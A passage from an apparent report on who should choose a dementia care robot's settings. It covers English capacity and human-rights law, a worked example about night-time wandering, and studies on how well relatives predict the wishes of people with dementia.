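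Mark might still have to follow the procedure if he bought the robot privately. Article 5 applies only if the state bears some responsibility, but the Supreme Court thought this fairly easy to show in care cases. It can be enough that public officials know what a private person is doing, so a council social worker who hears about the lock can't ignore it.

The procedure protects Irene only if someone starts it. In *After AGNI, are local authorities attempting to conclude proceedings inappropriately?* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026), a barrister complained that councils were using the new ruling to try to end cases that should continue. That is one side's view, but councils do save money when a case ends.

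If a setting does not deprive Irene of her liberty, the Mental Capacity Act and her right to a private life under Article 8 of the convention still apply. *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes a case in which a judge considered what Article 8 requires for twin sisters whose care did not deprive them of their liberty. Ruck Keene thinks much of this area of law was always about Article 8, and so about planning people's care properly.

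### Setting Irene's robot

Suppose Irene worked the early shift in a bakery for thirty years. Some nights she says she is off to work. By day she says she likes the air, wants to stay in her flat and was frightened when she got lost. The doctor has found no pain, infection or medicine that would explain the walking.

Under the best interests standard, Mark and the agency would start with the least restrictive setting that might work. The robot could turn on the hall light and tell her the time and, if true, that the bakery is closed. If she still leaves, it could alert a night worker who can reach her in ten minutes. She is happy outdoors and usually gets home by herself, which favours letting her go, but she has got lost twice. A reasonable decision might be to keep the door shut only when it is freezing or she isn't dressed for the weather, and only until the night worker arrives.

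Under the will and preferences approach, the people around her would ask what she is trying to do. The best interpretation is probably that she wants to walk and then come home. The robot would help her do that by waking someone to go with her or reminding her to take a location pendant she agreed to during the day. Holding the door shut for a few minutes on a freezing night is harder to defend on this view, but her fear of getting lost and her right to life both support it.

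The two standards would therefore have the robot behave in much the same way on most nights. They differ if all milder measures fail, Irene keeps getting lost and she still insists on going out. An English court could then approve a locked door as the lesser evil, and a German guardian could argue that the danger was considerable and that she couldn't recognise it. On the UN committee's reading, her safety alone could never justify the lock. Somebody would have to show that she herself wanted to stay in, judging by her life as a whole.

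In England, with no attorney, the settings would divide roughly as follows:

| Setting | Who can choose it |
|---|---|
| Hall light, chime, spoken prompt | Irene if she can, otherwise Mark |
| An alert to Mark when she goes out | Irene if she can, otherwise Mark, after asking her and her carers |
| Holding the door briefly in freezing weather while help comes | Mark, the agency and the clinical team together, with written reasons |
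| Barring the door every night, if she objects or her attitude is in serious doubt | The Court of Protection |
| Barring the door when she has capacity for the decision | Nobody |
| A lock that she can't open in a fire | Nobody |
| Hiding her protests from the people who review the setting | Nobody |

Mark can choose the first two alone, without a formal process, but he still has to involve his mother and act in her best interests. The Act doesn't require a meeting before someone briefly holds a door, but this setting restrains her and will apply on many nights, so he would be unwise to choose it by himself. If she begins to resist it, the agency should ask the council or a lawyer whether the case has to go to court.

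The settings that nobody may choose are ruled out for different reasons. If Irene can make the decision on a particular evening, the Court of Protection has no power to make it for her. A lock that would trap her in a fire can't be in her best interests, because it exposes her to a worse danger than the one it prevents. If the robot hides her protests, no reviewer can tell whether she accepts the setting, and under the new test her acceptance may decide whether the setting is lawful.

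If Irene moved into a care home, the question of locking the door would go to the council instead of the court. The home probably wouldn't need authorisation to lock its front door at night for residents who are content, but it would have to find out whether Irene was still trying to get to work.

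## Whether relatives choose as the person would

When Irene can't decide for herself, English law leaves some of her robot's settings to her son Mark, and the usual argument for trusting him is that he knows his mother. Researchers can test that claim by asking a person what they would want, separately asking a relative to predict the answer, and counting the matches. They have done this many times for medical treatment but much less often for everyday care. Evidence about robots is only beginning to appear, so this section has to rely on studies of medical and monitoring choices.

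### Guessing what a patient would want

The best-known estimate is that surrogates correctly predict a patient's treatment preferences 68% of the time. It comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), in which Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

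Nearly all of the 151 scenarios in those studies were about keeping someone alive. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) quotes one in which a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with little chance of waking. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops. Mark may know exactly how his mother feels about being nagged even if he has no idea how she would answer that question.

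Percentages can also make relatives look better than they are. A later study of stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, put four choices to 200 pairs. Relatives were right 76.5% of the time overall. But on kappa, a measure where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored between −0.02 and 0.18. The counts for three of the choices explain why:

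| Choice | Relatives right | Right if you always predict the common answer | Patients who gave the uncommon answer | Of these, correctly predicted by relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 5 | 1 |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 19 | 2 |
| A randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 43 | 9 |

A stranger who always gave the most common answer could have predicted the patients' choices more accurately than their relatives did. Relatives mostly failed to recognize when a patient wanted something unusual, and patients with unusual wishes are the ones who most need somebody who knows them.

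However, 100% agreement is too high a standard, because people don't always give the same answer themselves, as Boerstler and colleagues' kidney experiments showed. If patients depart from their usual answer 15% of the time, even a relative who knew them perfectly would match only about 85% of their answers.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that involved dementia or asked people to imagine having it. The median accuracy was 71%, and about half the studies fell between 64% and 75%. Accuracy was much lower in some studies. *Advance Care Planning in Dementia* (Harrison Dening, King and colleagues, 2016) reported interviews with 60 people who had early dementia but could still make their own decisions, and with their family carers. According to Clayton and colleagues' summary, the carers' accuracy averaged 39%. It was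 51% for treatment in the person's current health and 30% for treatment in terminal cancer. The studies are hard to compare because they offered different numbers of possible answers, and a relative choosing among many will miss more often than one choosing between two.

The result in the review most relevant to a care robot may be one from Hong Kong about where people wanted to live. Relatives correctly predicted a person's preference about residential care 62.5% of the time when the person had cognitive impairment, compared with 79.5% when the person did not.

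Clayton and colleagues are more hopeful than the 2006 review that talking beforehand helps. Five of their studies found that planning or discussion improved accuracy. In Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. That would raise a surrogate's accuracy from 60% to about 74%. But Moorman's 2009 analysis of 2,750 couples found no such benefit, so a single conversation can't be relied on to improve accuracy.

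### Confidence, and what relatives are trying to do

Mark may feel sure that he knows what his mother wants. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence with accuracy among 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over whose partners were in the same survey. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes "rather" or "very" well. Depending on the question, 35% to 81% gave exactly the right answer.

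Only 7.5% of participants were wrong about whether living without pain was important to their partner, but 41.8% were wrong about whether choosing where to die was. Meier and colleagues class choosing where to die as a matter of control, and it is much closer than pain relief to what an autonomy setting covers. Participants' confidence only weakly predicted their accuracy. Those who said they knew their partner's wishes very well got 0.66 more answers right out of 11 than those who said they did not. Some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, in which case their true accuracy is lower.

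Some relatives know what the person would choose but choose something else because they think it would be better for the person. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's wellbeing than to the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which relatives predicted better when researchers explicitly told them to choose as the patient would. A robot's app should therefore ask Mark "What would your mother choose?" and, separately, "What do you think is best for her?" If the answers differ, whoever reviews the setting should see both.

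Professionals may be no better than relatives at judging what a person wants. Shalowitz and colleagues report several studies in which physicians predicted patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates did. Mesman, Buchanan and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying Preferences in Persons with Dementia*, tested the preferences of people with dementia directly, then asked family members and care staff what those preferences were. Both groups were relatively inaccurate. If a care home takes control of the settings from a daughter who misjudges her parent's wishes, it may give that control to a manager who misjudges them just as often. The direct tests suggest a better remedy, which is to offer the person real choices and watch what they pick.

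### What people with dementia say they value

Knowing how much someone cares about their autonomy is different from predicting their choice about resuscitation. In 2011 Reamy and colleagues studied how well family caregivers knew the values of people with mild to moderate dementia, using 266 pairs of caregiver and patient. They asked how important autonomy, not being a burden, control, family and safety were to the person with dementia. *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) summarises the result as showing that caregivers underestimated the importance of all five. Clayton and colleagues report that the gaps ranged from 0.34 to 0.84, where 0 means perfect agreement.

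Caregivers in this study also underestimated how much safety mattered to the person, so the study doesn't show that relatives care too much about safety and too little about autonomy, though people often read it that way. Berridge and Wetle cite other work suggesting that relatives who take over decisions probably do give safety more weight, and autonomy less, than the older person would. The two findings are compatible, because a son can underestimate how much his mother cares about her own safety and still care about it more than she does.

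The difference matters for a slider, which depends on how one value compares with another. Suppose Irene would rate autonomy 9 out of 10 and safety 6, and the robot turns these into a value weight for autonomy of 9/15, or 0.60. If Mark guesses 6 and 4, he underestimates both, but the weight is still 0.60 and the robot behaves as she would want. If he guesses 3 and 5, the weight falls to 0.375. With the scores used earlier for the medication case, that is just low enough for the robot to report a missed dose instead of reminding her again. A finding that caregivers underestimate everything doesn't show which of these mistakes they would make.

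The size of the gap was related mainly to what the caregiver believed about the person's involvement in decisions. The person's cognitive functioning was related to the gap only on the question of not being a burden. This is mildly encouraging, because a family can change how it involves someone even though it can't change the dementia. But the study looked at only one point in time, so it can't show whether leaving someone out of decisions causes the misunderstanding or results from it.

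Later results are mixed. Reamy's 2013 study of 198 pairs, also in Clayton and colleagues' review, found that agreement declined slightly each year as the disease progressed, so relatives' understanding of the person may slowly become outdated. In Miller's 2019 study of 228 pairs, by contrast, about three quarters of relatives broadly shared the person's understanding of what mattered in their care, and the other quarter underestimated how much those things mattered. If that is typical, most families need little correction and a minority need a lot, but outsiders can't tell which families are in that minority.

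Relatives and people with dementia may also have different priorities. In the interviews for *Aging in place preferences of older adults with cognitive impairment*, people with dementia put help with daily life and social contact first, while their caregivers prioritized help with navigating the health system. People with dementia often found frequent care too intrusive, so they may not want a robot to check on them every hour.

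### Tracking, sensors and cameras

Monitoring technology is more like a care robot than resuscitation is, because it affects daily life and sends information to relatives. Researchers in Israel surveyed 296 people about who should decide whether someone with dementia carries a GPS tracker. The participants were older people without cognitive impairment, family caregivers, social workers, other professionals and social work students. They rated nine possible decision-makers and put the spouse and the most involved family caregiver ahead of the person with dementia, who came third.

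This evidence is about whom people trust with the decision. It doesn't show who would choose as the person would, and the sample included nobody with dementia. *Ethical aspects of using GPS for tracking people with dementia* (2012) gives the person a larger role. It recommends that the person, the family and professional carers decide together at the time of diagnosis, in structured meetings run by a professional team.

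Berridge and Wetle studied whether parents and their adult children agree about technologies for the parent. They interviewed 18 women who received Meals on Wheels and 10 of the women's adult children, separately and at home. The women lived alone, were 77 on average and had several chronic illnesses, but the recruiters left out anyone who showed signs of dementia. The interviewer described three technologies and asked how each would affect things such as the woman's privacy, safety and freedom. The table shows how many people in the ten pairs were open to using each one, now or later.

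| Technology | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors in the home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 24-hour cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a pair disagreed, the child liked the technology and the mother didn't. Ten pairs are far too few to estimate how common this is, and Berridge and Wetle say they did not intend the counts to generalise. Still, the disagreements are hard to attribute to chance misunderstandings, because they all went in the same direction.

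All ten children also thought their mother would not understand the basic function of the technologies, but every mother could explain all three in her own words. Seven of the ten children didn't think it was important for their mother to fully understand the technologies. A son or daughter who thinks this way might set up a robot without asking her, sincerely believing that asking would be pointless.

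Three of the children were already considering a camera. All three said it would have no effect on their mother's privacy, but their mothers all strongly opposed cameras because of privacy. Mothers and children disagreed about how a camera would affect privacy, even though they defined privacy in almost the same way, as being alone, unwatched and free to do as one likes.

In other families the child predicted the mother's view accurately. One said that her mother "would hate that, and I would love it". But nine of the ten were confident they could persuade their mothers, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted." Relatives in the ACCOMPANY focus groups relied on persuasion too. Better prediction would not help these mothers, because their children already know what they want and expect to persuade them otherwise.

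A mother may not want her children to know some things about her life. Most of the women worried that monitoring could expose a romantic relationship, and one, who rejected sensors, told the interviewer at the end that she was in love. Another mentioned sneaking forbidden food from the refrigerator. A daughter who doesn't know about the relationship can't take it into account when she decides whether a robot may enter the bedroom, and her mother can't correct her without revealing it. Even close relatives face this limit as surrogates, which is a good reason to let residents answer some questions about a robot in private.

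### Evidence on robots and software agents

The most direct comparison of the two groups comes from a pilot in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met Sava, a humanoid Pepper robot that makes conversation and offers emotional support. The team is developing it for people with mild cognitive impairment. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton report in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* that both groups cared most about compatibility and the quality of social interaction. Nearly everyone thought such a robot could help with loneliness, but many worried that it would talk down to people.

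So older people and their relatives can want broadly the same things from a robot. But the article doesn't compare answers within each family, and one would expect little disagreement about liking a robot's company. A better test would be to ask both groups what Sava should do when the older person refuses their medicine. Respess and colleagues say that a robot needs to determine when to dispense medicine that the patient hasn't asked for, but they don't report what the two groups thought about this.

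*Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) reports interviews about a software agent that would help with an older person's health. Caregivers wanted to control the agent because they felt ultimately responsible. Most of the older adults with memory impairment wanted the agent to take an active part in decisions, usually by joining the family's discussions. One 69-year-old man imagined two meetings, the first for the family to sort out its own disagreements and the second to talk things through with the "bot". He didn't want the family to just give it new instructions.

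Preferences about robots are also more specific than a single balance between autonomy and safety. A participant in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) said a robot should know whether the person likes "being told or asked". Participants thought notifications should depend on how disoriented the person is and on the time of day. Mark might well be good at judging these preferences, since a son who has spent years getting his mother to put a coat on probably knows whether to tell her or ask her, even if he doesn't know what she thinks about resuscitation.

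The way researchers ask about autonomy affects how important it appears. In their nursing home study, Zhong and Schmiedel heard about safety more often than autonomy. They suggest this was because safety was relevant the whole time the robot was taking someone to therapy, while autonomy mostly came up when a resident refused to go. A relative who judges importance by how often each subject comes up at home could wrongly conclude that autonomy hardly matters to someone who has not had to defend it lately.

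Longer trials could show whether relatives' choices match the person's over time. UNH is following five families for about six months each, which its researchers consider long enough to see the disease progress and the robot adapt. If they asked the person and the relative for their preferred settings at the start and again every month, they could make this missing comparison, although five families would be too few to generalize from.

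### Let's Talk Tech: writing the answers down early

A relative has less to guess if the person has already said what they want. Berridge and others built a web tool called Let's Talk Tech for people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment to use with a care partner, usually a relative. It explains several technologies used in dementia care, prompts them to talk about each one, and records what the person with dementia would want.

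In a pilot, 29 pairs who lived together completed Let's Talk Tech. Afterwards, the care partners showed medium to large improvements in how well they knew the person's preferences and how prepared they felt to make decisions about technology. The pilot had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from taking part in a study and thinking about the subject for an hour or two. *The "Let's Talk Tech" Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use* describes a plan for a randomised trial with two groups of 60 pairs, which should give a firmer answer. MediFind's *Mechanistic Study of the Let's Talk Tech Dyadic Behavioral Intervention* lists usual care alone for the control group and an estimated completion date of April 2026.

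A record of a person's preferences helps only if someone sees it when it is needed. In *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2025), 15 pairs used the tool, and 32 clinicians at memory clinics looked at one of the reports it produces. Ten of the care partners wanted to share the report with other family members, and eight with clinicians. Thirty of the clinicians said they would want their patients' reports, and 25 wanted them in the electronic health record. This is a good sign, but clinicians who say they would read a report may not manage to do so during a short appointment.

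The person completes the tool together with the relative. This is awkward given what Berridge and Wetle found, because the relative may be confident of changing the person's mind and may be the one the person wants to keep things from. A private section would help, with the person deciding which answers the relative may see.

Clayton and colleagues' own study, LEAD, covers end-of-life care, but a robot maker could use one of its steps for settings. The person with early signs of dementia fills in a guide to their values and preferences, and a relative separately fills in the same guide with predictions of their answers. The two then compare answers and discuss the differences. The seven conversations that pairs recorded lasted from about 3 to 25 minutes. Irene and Mark could do the same with ten short questions about her robot, such as whether it should tell him when she goes out at night.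 If he predicts nine of her answers correctly, she has some reason to trust him with later questions, and if he predicts only five, they can discuss the others while she is still able to.

Mark would still have to interpret the answers later. Irene may have rejected a door alert at a time when she never went out at night, and at 80 she can't be asked about a machine that won't exist until she is 84. Because Let's Talk Tech is designed for a single use, families would need to return to it as things change. Recording her reasons would also help. "No alerts, because Mark will worry" can guide a decision about a new kind of alert far better than "no alerts".

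### Predicting the person's choice by algorithm

If relatives often guess wrong, a computer program might be more accurate. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues proposed one for patients whose wishes nobody knows, called a population-based treatment indicator. A doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics, such as age, sex, education and religion, and the program would estimate what similar people want in that situation.

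They didn't yet have the data for such a detailed version, so they tested a crude one built from surveys of the American public. In one of these, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The resulting rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate. Otherwise, it predicts that the patient doesn't.

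On scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the scenarios suitable for the comparison were easier than the rest. The researchers also had to decide how the rule should treat vague phrases such as "unlikely" to recover, and their decisions could have affected the result. Even so, the rule, a single sentence about Americans in general, did surprisingly well to match people who had known the patient for decades.

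The main objection is that such a program predicts what a group wants, and the patient may want something different. Irene's bakery, her marriage and her dislike of being fussed over would not affect the prediction unless they were in the database. Shalowitz and colleagues accept that the program will make mistakes about individuals, but they reply that relatives do too, and that the choice should depend on which makes fewer. They add that better data could improve the program, while the usual ways of improving relatives' predictions don't seem to work.

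That is a strong reply if all mistakes are equally bad, but the stroke study suggests that the two methods fail different people. Across the three choices in the table, relatives made 86 mistakes, while always predicting the common answer would have produced 67. Those 67 were all the uncommon answers, and relatives predicted 12 of them correctly. The rule is therefore safer for someone with ordinary wishes, while a relative is slightly better for someone with unusual ones. A program that used more personal data might narrow the difference, but a care robot would probably have to collect those data by watching the resident.

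People may want more than accuracy. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about which decision gets made or about who makes it. A mother might want her son to decide for her, even if he makes an honest mistake where a computer would have guessed correctly. They suggest letting people say in advance whether they would rather rely on a relative or a computer. A milder option is to show the prediction to the relative, who still decides.

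A care robot's factory default is already a crude prediction of what residents want. If a maker chose its defaults by surveying residents, this would be roughly what Shalowitz and colleagues proposed. Suppose 80% of residents in Irene's position want the robot to alert someone when they go out at night, and sons like Mark guess right 70% of the time. Following the default would satisfy more residents than following the sons, but it would fail the other 20%. A sensible compromise is to start from the default and let Mark change it if he can point to something Irene has said or done. He could change it because "she always hated people checking up on her", but not because "I'd sleep better". The survey would have to include people with dementia, or it would measure only what other people imagine they would want if they had dementia.

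The medical debate is also about patients who can't respond, whereas Irene can. If Mark's choice or the default setting for the chime is wrong for her, she will probably show it within a week, and someone can change it. Early mistakes about a robot are therefore much less serious than mistakes about a ventilator, provided somebody is watching how she reacts. Her reaction is weaker evidence about an alert that goes silently to Mark's phone, because she may never notice it.
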